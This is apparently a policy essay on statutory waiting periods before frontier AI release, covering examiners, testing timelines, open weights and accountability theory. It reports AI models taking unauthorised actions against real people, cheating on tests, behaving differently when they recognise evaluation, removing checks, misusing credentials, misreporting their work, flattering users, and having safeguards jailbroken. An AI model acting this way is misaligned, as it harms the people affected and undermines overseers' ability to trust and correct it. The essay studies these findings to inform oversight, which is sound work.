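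Most of this would count as deployment under the FRONTIER Act's definition, so a waiting period would stop it. Defenders would lose a month of preparation, though the delay would not help attackers. A legislature could exempt trusted partners, but the wait would then no longer prevent misuse by a partner's employee, theft of a partner's login details, or harmful actions by the model on a partner's network. The exemption would also need to limit how many people have access, because fifty partner companies with 10,000 employees each could give half a million people access to a model that the law treated as unreleased.

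Government use raises the same difficulty. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer delay publishing its report on a model that it deploys under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, but the developer would have to send the report to the Commerce Department by the time of that deployment. A waiting-period statute with a similar exception could let an intelligence agency use a model operationally while the examining bodies were still testing it. Those bodies could not protect the agency from a flaw they had not yet found, and the public might not know that anyone was using the model.

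Examining a model can itself cause harm. Nolan reports that during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests in July, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off key safeguards, and it is now building new network controls. A waiting period with two examining bodies adds two places where such an accident could happen.

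### Training and storage

The developer can also keep training during the wait. OpenAI had paused a large reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, while it tightened security. It restarted the run on August 28, six days before it launched GPT-6 Astra. If that launch had required a thirty-day wait, the run could have continued throughout it, and the company might have had a considerably stronger model in-house by the time the public received Astra. The wait would have delayed access for outside users, including defenders, without slowing the developer's progress.

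The weights of a finished model are worth stealing whether or not the law allows its release. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk therefore covers storage as well as development, use and deployment, and its list of critical safety incidents begins with unauthorised access to the weights. OpenAI encrypts saved versions of Astra and restricts access to them. A waiting period does not require such precautions unless the legislature adds them.

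The wait could make theft of the model slightly less likely, since a public service usually needs copies in more data centres. Sending copies to two examining bodies would make theft more likely. The bodies could avoid this by testing the model on the developer's servers, but the developer might then be able to see which weaknesses they were looking for.

### When the model changes

An acceptance applies to a particular model with particular safeguards and tools, and developers change all three. While testing GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that both versions of the model were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). It then adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse, according to Mowshowitz, who cites the system card. An examiner who had tested only the earlier configuration would not have tested the one customers received.

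Changes continue after launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and by September 29 had added "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An examiner who had spent the wait testing a chatbot would not have tested these agents. OpenAI also expected Astra's launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended and planned to keep adjusting them to reduce interruptions. Regulatory acceptance based on the strict launch settings might not justify looser ones.

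The bills in Congress handle these changes through the term "substantial modification". A substantial modification would lead to a new NSA review under the American AI Security Act. The FRONTIER Act defines the term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing the model's weights and adding a feature. The Commerce Department would write the detailed criteria.

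This definition would probably cover always-on agents. It fits further training less well, because a developer can retrain a model and offer it through the same service. Elsewhere, when adding up the computing power behind a model, the bill treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as kinds of substantial modification. The regulations would have to specify whether a retrained model is a modified model, a new one or neither. Close version numbers would not justify transferring an acceptance from one model to another. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, partly because of how well it stayed within its authorisation, and released GPT-6.2 nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

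Restarting the wait after every change would discourage repairs. In the imaginary release, an examiner reports a faulty safeguard on day 20. If the developer fixes it on day 25 and must then wait another thirty days, it cannot launch until day 55. It would therefore have an incentive to launch the faulty version on day 30 and repair it the next day. But if the wait never restarts, the developer could make a large change on day 29 and launch a model that nobody had examined. A better rule would give examiners a few days to test a repair and require a new full wait only for new training, new tools or weaker safeguards.

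Suppose a developer is ready to ship four models in seven weeks, and the regulator accepts each one as soon as it is ready. The launch dates under a 30-day wait depend on how the statute treats overlapping clocks:

| Model | Acceptance | Launch if clocks overlap | Launch if examiners take one model at a time | Launch if each version replaces the last and restarts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
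| A | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Never |
| B | Day 16 | Day 46 | Day 60 | Never |
| C | Day 33 | Day 63 | Day 90 | Never |
| D | Day 49 | Day 79 | Day 120 | Day 79 |

With overlapping clocks, the developer keeps its pace and every model launches a month late. The examiners have two models to examine at once for 41 of the 79 days. If they take one model at a time, D launches 71 days after its acceptance, and the queue grows for as long as the developer keeps up its pace. If each version replaces the last, the public receives nothing until the developer stops making improvements. These dates exclude the regulator's eight-week review. With that review included, a developer that kept up this pace would have about five models between submission and launch at any time, and it would also lose money on each delay.

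A threshold for substantial modification could reduce the examiners' work. If B were a minor update to A, and D a minor update to C, the examiners would have only two models to study. B could launch on day 30 under A's acceptance, and D on day 63 under C's. The developer might divide a large change into several small ones to stay below the threshold. To prevent this, the regulator should compare each new version with the last one that examiners studied, even if several minor updates have appeared since.

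### Open weights

A developer cannot take back published weights. Anthropic could cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June only because the models ran on computers it controlled. Many safeguards depend on the same control. OpenAI protects Astra partly with separate classifiers that look for misuse, stricter limits on suspicious accounts, and monitoring that can stop a task. None of these would apply to a downloaded model, and a skilled user could retrain it to refuse fewer requests.

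The last days before release therefore matter more for open weights. Suppose examiners find a serious flaw ten days after launch. With a hosted model, the public is exposed to the risk from launch until the developer fixes the model. With open weights, the developer can release a repaired version, but people can keep using the flawed one indefinitely. If the examiners had found the flaw ten days before launch, the developer could have fixed either model before releasing it.

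Default release is also harder to justify for open weights. If examiners run out of time on a hosted model, they can finish after launch, and the regulator may still be able to act on what they find. For open weights, a legislature could forbid publication until the examination was complete, with a firm outer limit so that a slow office could not block a model forever. It could also require a period of hosted access first, followed by a new waiting period before the weights became public. The FRONTIER Act already lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification. During the hosted period, customers would find some of the faults while the developer could still correct them, though researchers who needed the weights would have to wait longer.

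The US framework takes nearly the opposite approach and leaves open models out of its review. Axios reports that the framework also expressly disclaims any restriction on them after release, though a restriction at that point would achieve little.

A national waiting period also has limited reach. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open models from China. An American waiting period would hold back American open models while Chinese companies published theirs on their own schedule. American developers could fairly call this a competitive disadvantage, but their own weights would still be just as hard to recall after release.

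## What examiners can find in the time

The time an examining body needs to find a flaw the regulator missed depends on the kind of flaw. A careful reader can spot errors in the developer's argument without using the model. Other flaws show up only in testing, and some appear only after a very large number of people have used the model, which can't happen during a waiting period. In the imaginary release, the examiners have twenty days, or about fourteen working days, before they report. Outside evaluators of real models have usually had less time.

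### Errors in the argument

An examiner can check much of a developer's case just by reading it. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) takes up about sixty pages and has eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist unnoticed. Anthropic supports this claim partly with its own tests of how its models behave. Elsewhere, it lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An examiner could compare these passages and ask how much support the claim would still have if the tests had misled the company.

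Many errors in the paperwork are minor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on June 9, rated the alignment risk "low" in its summary but "very low" in the body. Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25. The company also found that it had run one of its tests, which measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, on a mixture of processors, so scores depended partly on the hardware. When Anthropic repeated the test on a fixed processor, the score of an earlier model, Opus 4.7, rose by 46%. An outsider with the test's configuration could have noticed the fault, though Anthropic's own staff had missed it through several generations of models. Neither error changed a conclusion about safety.

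It matters more which evidence a conclusion depends on. Anthropic stopped relying on a set of tasks meant to show that a model could not do serious AI research, because Mythos 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but one. It still concluded that the model could not replace its senior researchers, mainly because staff who had used it every day thought so, and because its abilities were in line with the existing trend. An examiner could see from the document alone that the main evidence now came from the developer's own staff, and could ask to interview them.

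Getting answers from a developer takes time. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, sent OpenAI a list of questions on November 5, 2025, while evaluating the company's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max model. One topic was whether training had given the model an incentive to hide its reasoning. OpenAI answered the most critical questions five days later, and METR assumed the answers were true without verifying them. An examining body with legal powers could demand the documents behind the answers, but a five-day exchange would use a quarter of its twenty days.

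### How long evaluators have had

Developers often do not disclose how long outsiders had to test a model. The blogger miclchen used an AI model to search for cases in which they did, and quoted the original documents in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The table gives the main cases from 2025 and 2026, with Fable 5 added from its system card.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time with the model |
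|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's count, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with access from four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
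| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week, including at least two or three days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Fable 5 (safeguards) | June 2026 | UK AISI | About two or three days of results, with testing unfinished at release |

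A thirty-day wait would therefore be longer than any of these periods. The EU's Code of Practice recommends at least 20 business days (about four weeks) for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The imaginary statute allows less, because its examiners must report on day 20. To meet the European figure and still leave ten days for the developer and the regulator to respond, the legislature would have to set a wait of about 38 days.

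Evaluators also lose days to the developer's schedule. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4 and a second version on November 7. On November 11 it learned that the second version was final. A day later, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and said that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. A wait that starts after acceptance should avoid some of this trouble, because by then the developer has to know which version it intends to release.

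Some work cannot be done in a short waiting period. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long. In two weeks, examiners can read the file, run the tests they already have and attack the safeguards. In a month, they can also follow up on what they find. In eight weeks, they might also be able to design tests for a model that behaves differently from its predecessors, which is where a regulator using standard tests is most likely to have missed something.

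### What testing has found

UK AISI's work on Fable 5 shows what skilled testers can find in a few days. Anthropic gave the institute the final launch version of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Within hours, the testers found a weakness that affected single questions about attacking computer systems. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a long one. They were still working on this when Anthropic launched the model on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department issued its order over a reported way around the safeguards, which may or may not have been related to what the testers found.

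A thirty-day wait would have given UK AISI roughly ten times as long, probably enough to establish whether the weakness extended to long tasks. Anthropic already knew about the weakness and had reported it in its own system card, so the wait would not have alerted the company to it.

Other testers of the same or similar safeguards found less. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on them without success. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt an earlier approach to the launch version, then completed one task involving a flaw in the Firefox browser and several simpler tasks. A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of effort, and produced two narrow successes. The comparison with UK AISI is loose, because the contestants had poorer access and attacked an older model with similar protections, and UK AISI's first success involved single questions, not whole tasks. Even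 so, it suggests that the choice of examiner may matter more than another week of testing.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but did not expect them to be perfect. An examining body with good staff and twenty days should therefore expect to find some weakness in almost any model protected in this way, so knowing only that one exists is of little use to the regulator. The regulator also needs to know how much skill and time the attack took, how much harmful help the model then gave, and whether the developer can fix the problem.

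Some of the most important findings come from tests designed for another purpose. UK AISI was measuring hacking ability in July when it recorded unauthorised actions, most of them by Mythos 5. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). At that rate, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in thirty runs would have been over 90%. Anthropic had already given Mythos 5 to selected partners in June. If a waiting period had applied to that release, examiners could have found the problem by running the same test in their first weeks. Anthropic later found severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of simulation runs with Mythos 5, which suggests that the behaviour was easy to produce once someone knew to look for it.

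Testing also reveals faults in the tests themselves. UK AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking exercises with clear rules and ran each model 475 times. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that all five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. UK AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so a regulator that had accepted such scores at face value would benefit from a second examiner reading the transcripts, even if the correction made the model look less dangerous.

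Different examiners can also reach different conclusions about the same model. Mowshowitz lists the outside evaluations of GPT-6.2 Astra in OpenAI's system card. UK AISI placed the model at the frontier for hacking ability, while the security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. In biology, OpenAI's own high-level tests showed a slight decline, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and Sequitur Research found large improvements. A regulator that had relied on one of these evaluators would have learned something from the others, but would then have had to decide which to believe. If the disagreement appeared on day 20 of a 30-day period, there might not be enough time left to resolve it.

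The developer still has the most time to examine a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own tests. The company told Bloomberg that, besides having trouble staying within its authorisation, the model fell short in how it described its work to users. An outside examiner could probably have found this behaviour by giving the model many realistic tasks and reading the results. It would have been harder for the examiner to decide whether the behaviour was bad enough to stop a release, because OpenAI was comparing the model with the company's own standards. OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, although it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

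No waiting period was needed to catch the problem in GPT-6.1, since the model would never have reached a regulator. The case also suggests that examiners should expect to find less than the developer did. They see only models that the developer has chosen to release and the regulator has approved, so most flaws that standard tests can reveal should be gone. The remaining problems are those that neither the developer nor the regulator looked for, or that both decided to accept.

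### Flaws that need many users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. The company explained that May that results from its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for this kind of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, and it released the update.

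The public noticed the model's sycophancy within three days, though the tests had missed it. A waiting period might still have helped, because sycophancy is not especially hard to measure. An examiner who had thought to test for it could have confirmed the testers' suspicions in a few days. It would have been much harder to judge how flattery affects a person who talks to the model every evening for a month, or how many such people there are.

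The law would also have had to cover the update. Outside testers had the original GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its launch in May 2024, by miclchen's estimate. The update that introduced the flaw came eleven months later, and a statute might well have treated it as too small to need a new wait.

Other failures are rare. If one occurs once in a million conversations, examiners who run 100,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it, while a service that handles a hundred million conversations a day would produce about a hundred cases daily. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. The company's own use of a model before release provides some of that observation, but it reflects the work of AI researchers and may not show how the model behaves with other people. Doubling a thirty-day wait would not solve this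 problem, but a staged release might, because it adds real users gradually.

### Models that recognise tests

Longer testing helps less if the model behaves differently during a test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated "evaluation awareness". In one of UK AISI's tests of a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), which reported on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model may not have acted on that possibility, but examiners can rarely assume that a model thinks its work is real.

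This suspicion does not always appear in a model's output. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. An examiner who searched the transcripts for remarks about testing would therefore have found fewer from the newer model, even though it recognised tests more often.

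Telling a model that it is being tested can distort the result, as a small experiment shows. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice began the instructions with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. An examiner who saw only the 7% figure would have badly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats, though the result is tentative because it comes from a single artificial task and a few days' work.

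Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved on a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed what the test was for, but in only 22.8% when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions.

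More runs of the same test would not correct either error. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but the results remain just as misleading if the model recognises every run as a test. The scores can still help compare models, since OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. An examiner could therefore be fairly confident that a new model was worse than the last one, but much less confident about how often it would misbehave after release.

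Extra days are more useful if examiners spend them making tests more realistic or looking inside the model. Anthropic did both for Mythos 5, using real company code in some tests and suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness in others. It concluded that this awareness probably had not undermined its overall assessment. For Mythos 5.2, it reported that internal signs of awareness appeared to influence a choice in 43% of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

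An examiner who can only send the model questions cannot carry out this kind of internal check. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings, and that without it they may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control. If a statute guaranteed thirty days but only ordinary customer access, examiners would have plenty of time, but only for the tests that are most distorted when a model detects that it is being tested.

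### Testing run by AI

AI can do some of the examiners' work much faster than people can. OpenAI gives "auditor agents" large amounts of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave. The agents change the task, observe the response and try again. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Anthropic built a similar agent to attack Fable 5's safeguards on a set of short hacking tasks. It got the model to complete 5% of them, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. With tools like these, examiners could run tests in a weekend that would take a human team weeks.

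People must still check what AI monitors flag. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an AI monitor read 385 runs and flagged 27 as possible cheating. METR's staff reviewed those 27 and confirmed 14. Another search, for signs of deliberate underperformance, flagged seven runs, all false alarms. Reading 27 transcripts instead of 385 saves much time, but the monitor was based on GPT-5, which OpenAI also made. An examining body that uses a company's model to judge another of its models might miss faults the two share.

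AI testing could plausibly let examiners do a month's work on safeguards in a week, which would be an argument for a shorter wait, but interviews and trials with human experts would take about as long as they do now. For Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic recruited specialists for trials that tested whether the model could help people plan biological attacks, and outside experts graded the results.

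### Who would do the examining

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. CAISI has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. If five developers each released four covered models a year, CAISI's budget would come to $500,000 per model, assuming it did nothing else.

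UK AISI is better equipped, but its capacity is still limited. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, or about one every three and a half weeks. A single developer shipping four models in seven weeks would exceed that pace.

An accident can also stop the work. After reporting the unauthorised actions in August, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could not resume most of its evaluation work until around October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A thirty-day wait that began in mid-August would have ended during the pause. Under a default release rule, the developer could then have launched the model without the tests most relevant to hacking.

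Voluntary access leaves examiners dependent on the companies they examine. Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, weeks after the institute reported on Mythos 5, as Ticong recounts. Neither side has given a public reason, so it would be unfair to call this retaliation. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. METR said OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A statutory waiting period could improve on voluntary access by giving examiners a right to access the model and to publish without the developer's approval.

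Independence from the government is a separate problem. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could soften findings to suit the AI industry, while others think closer ties could bring CAISI more money and influence. If the regulator that accepts models answered to the same White House, CAISI would have little freedom to report findings that embarrassed the regulator.

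The NSA has a different conflict of interest under Executive Order 14409, because it sets the classified standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. But they depend on the government agencies whose judgements they would be checking, so they would find it easier to resist pressure from a developer than from the Pentagon.

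## How examiners without a veto can change a release

In the imaginary release, an examining body reports on day 20 that a reworded request gets past a safeguard that the safety case relies on. The developer may lawfully launch on day 30. Whether the report changes anything depends on who reads it in those ten days, what they have the power to do, and what consequences they would face for ignoring it.

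### The developer and the regulator

The developer can act fastest because it needs nobody's permission to repair a safeguard or postpone a launch. But it needs enough detail to reproduce the attack and a reason to delay the launch. A published report provides part of that reason. If criminals later exploit the same weakness, a court can ask what the developer did after day 20.

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in June gives a rough idea of how long a fix can take. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the bypass that had alarmed the government. The classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before. The government withdrew its order after eighteen days, which included the repair, the tests and the negotiations. Ten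 days would be tight for a repair of this kind and probably too short for one that required retraining the model.

The two sides could also spend the ten days arguing about how bad the flaw is. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests it considers harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. The examiner would therefore have to show whether the bypass goes beyond that margin. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for such findings with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily other people could find the technique. If the regulator had adopted a scale like this when it accepted the safety case, it could compare the examiner's score with the level it had agreed to tolerate.

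The regulator needs a legal power to reopen its acceptance quickly. Proving by day 30 that the acceptance was wrong may be impossible. With a power to suspend the acceptance for, say, two weeks, the regulator would only have to find that the examiners' report raised a serious doubt. The regulator also has a motive to do nothing, because a reversal would show that it made a mistake a month earlier. A duty to answer the examiners in writing before release makes inaction harder to defend. The regulator can still disagree with them, but a legislator can read its answer after an accident.

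### Other authorities, customers and legislators

Another government body may have powers that the accepting regulator lacks. A consumer protection agency might act against misleading claims about a model's safety, and an export control office might restrict who can use it. To act within ten days, the body must receive the report, understand it and already have a suitable power. A statute can easily ensure that the body receives the report by naming it as a recipient.

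Customers can respond to a published report by delaying their use of the model or demanding a repair before they sign. A bank with two suppliers can do this in an afternoon, but a small company that has built its product on one developer's models has little choice. Insurers are slower because they can usually change their prices and exclusions only when they write or renew a policy. Legislators can't pass a law in ten days, but they can question the regulator at a hearing, and a hearing on day 26 might persuade it to suspend.

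All this pressure depends on outsiders being able to judge the finding. With a cybersecurity flaw, the examiners have to leave out details that would help an attacker, and those details are often the ones that show how serious the flaw is. The public would then read that an official body considers the flaw grave and the developer considers it trivial. A second specialist body with access to the full report could settle some of these disputes if it worked quickly.

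### Time for defenders

Some people can use the wait without changing the release. If examiners discover that a new model can break into a widely used program, the program's maker can fix the flaw before the public gets the model. The maker can do this even if the developer and the regulator both ignore the examiners' findings.

Defenders need either access to the model or details of the flaws that others have found by using it. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early release of Mythos in April, gave some of them access. A waiting period that ruled out such a programme would leave defenders with only what the examiners chose to tell them. In the United States, examiners could report the flaws they find to the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Executive Order 14409 established.

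Examiners should report flaws in other people's software as they find them, rather than saving them for their report. Suppose they find a flaw in a popular email server on day 5, and its maker takes a week to write and test a patch. Telling the maker at once gives its customers eighteen days to install the patch before the model's launch, whereas waiting for the report on day 20 leaves them three. Even with prompt reporting, organisations that are slow to install patches may end up worse off, because attackers can study a patch to work out what it fixes.

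A wait can also delay defenders' access to useful tools. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* argues that government control of access keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and describes the model as better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. If that is right, withholding such a model from everyone would hurt defenders more than attackers. OpenAI had a commercial interest in making this argument, but the argument supports giving defenders access during the wait, whether or not the wait itself is justified.

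### Acting before the fact

In a 1987 article on administrative procedure, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast gave a general reason for building delay into government decisions. An agency that must announce its plans and collect evidence in public can't surprise politicians with a decision it has already made, so they have time to object before the new policy gains supporters.

In a 1989 sequel, *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explained why timing matters so much. In their model, the House, the Senate and the president each have a favourite policy, and they enact a compromise that lies somewhere between the three. The agency then carries out a different policy. If the new policy lies between the three favourites, at least one party prefers it to the compromise and will veto any attempt to go back. If it lies outside them, all three can gain from a correction,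 but they now bargain from a new starting point and will probably reach a different deal. Because politicians can't simply undo what the agency did, even when they see exactly what it was, the article concludes that effective control has to restrict the agency before it acts.

Launching a model moves the starting point in a similar way. On day 20 of a waiting period, nobody outside the developer has built anything on the model. Within weeks of launch, hospitals and software companies may depend on it, and legislators who would have liked more testing will hear from constituents who don't want to lose it.

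However, the waiting period in the imaginary statute gives politicians only part of what the theory recommends. Release is the default, so the model launches on day 30 if the legislature is too divided or busy to act. Opponents still have to assemble a majority or persuade the regulator to stop the release, but they can try before the model has customers.

Under the same theory, politicians can avoid having to watch an agency themselves by relying on "fire alarms", which are complaints from the people a law is supposed to benefit. Examiners could raise the alarm for a public that cannot test a frontier model. But McCubbins and colleagues add that an alarm restrains an agency only if the agency believes its overseers can reverse its decision or punish it.

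Scholars of accountability make the same point more strongly. In 1999 the political scientist Andreas Schedler distinguished between answerability, a duty to inform and explain, and enforcement, the capacity to punish. He regarded exposure without punishment as a weak form of accountability. Mark Bovens later included the possibility of consequences in his definition of accountability. By that definition, an official who only has to explain a decision, and risks nothing by explaining it badly, is not fully accountable. On this view, a duty to reply to the examiners is worth little unless somebody can penalise a poor reply.

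Studies of real agencies give both sides some support and show how procedures go wrong. In *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, Potter followed more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus and found that agencies slowed down when the president, Congress or the courts were more likely to oppose a rule. An AI regulator that expected criticism could likewise time its acceptance so that the thirty days fell in a summer recess. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined public comments on a reform of Medicare's payments to doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was meant to help. If AI examiners invited comments in the same way, developers would probably send the most detailed ones.

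Bawn (1995), in *Political Control Versus Expertise*, identifies a trade-off that affects the choice of examiner. Procedures that strengthen political control tend to produce little new technical information, while those that encourage technical competence often let an agency depart from what politicians wanted. For example, a month of hearings and public comments could alert Congress to a controversial model without revealing anything new about it, whereas politicians might not read the many findings that a month of testing could produce.

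### A delay with advice at the end of it

American government purchasing has combined a delay with non-binding advice for decades. A company that loses a bid for a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government on behalf of Congress. If the company files in time, the law usually freezes the contract for up to 100 days while GAO examines the award. If GAO upholds the protest, it can only recommend a remedy, but it must tell Congress about every agency that doesn't fully follow its recommendation.

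Agencies nearly always follow GAO's recommendations. On November 23, 2026, GAO reported that no agency had failed to fully carry out a recommendation in fiscal year 2026, and that it had decided every protest within 100 days. The yearly figures below come from National Law Review's *GAO’s FY 2026 Bid Protest Report*. The effectiveness rate is the share of protests in which the protester obtained some relief, either from GAO upholding the protest or from the agency voluntarily correcting its decision.

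| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Decided on the merits | Upheld | Share of merits decisions upheld | Effectiveness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 | 13% | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 | 31% | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 | 16% | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 | 14% | 52% |
| 2026 | 1,587 | 412 | 43 | 10% | 50% |

Crowell & Moring's *2026 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2026) notes that the 10% rate is the lowest in GAO's annual reports, which go back to 2001. Yet of the 1,676 protests GAO closed in fiscal year 2025, 52%, or about 870, brought the protester some relief (GAO, 2025). GAO upheld only 53. In the other 800 or so, the agency changed course before GAO ruled.

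These numbers overstate the count of separate mistakes, because several protests against one contract count as several cases. Agencies also don't have to say why they took corrective action. Some will have found a real error, but others may have decided that redoing part of an evaluation was quicker than defending it for three months with the contract frozen. An AI developer facing a wait might likewise make an easy change to satisfy the examiners, whether or not it made the model safer.

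The Air Force's 2025 refusal to follow a GAO recommendation suggests how much the freeze contributes to GAO's influence. The Air Force wanted portable satellite terminals that already had a particular certification when companies submitted their bids. It chose iGov's $180 million offer, which included a terminal that still needed recertification, over ATP's $300 million offer, which included a certified one. GAO upheld ATP's protest in December 2024 and recommended that the Air Force reevaluate the bids or rewrite its requirements. The Air Force didn't dispute the error. But ATP had filed too late to trigger the automatic freeze, and iGov had been carrying out the order for months. The Air Force refused to reopen the competition, citing the cost of ending iGov's contract and delays that would harm national security.

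The case closely fits the theory of the finished fact, but it is a single case with another plausible explanation. The Air Force also thought a new evaluation would probably give the order to ATP, at a much higher price and for a terminal with fewer of the optional features it wanted, so it might have resisted even with the contract frozen. Timing also matters under GAO's own rules. When GAO chooses a remedy, it considers how much of the contract the winner has already performed and what a change would cost the government. Without a freeze, its advice can therefore become milder as the work goes on.

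An agency that loses an argument with GAO also faces pressure from other institutions. Congress, which controls the agency's budget, learns its name. A disappointed company can take its case to the US Court of Federal Claims, which can order an agency to stop, and Crowell & Moring mentions reports that more companies now go there first. Agencies award contracts every year, so they will face GAO again. GAO can't punish anyone, but it works alongside institutions that can, so its record doesn't refute the accountability scholars.

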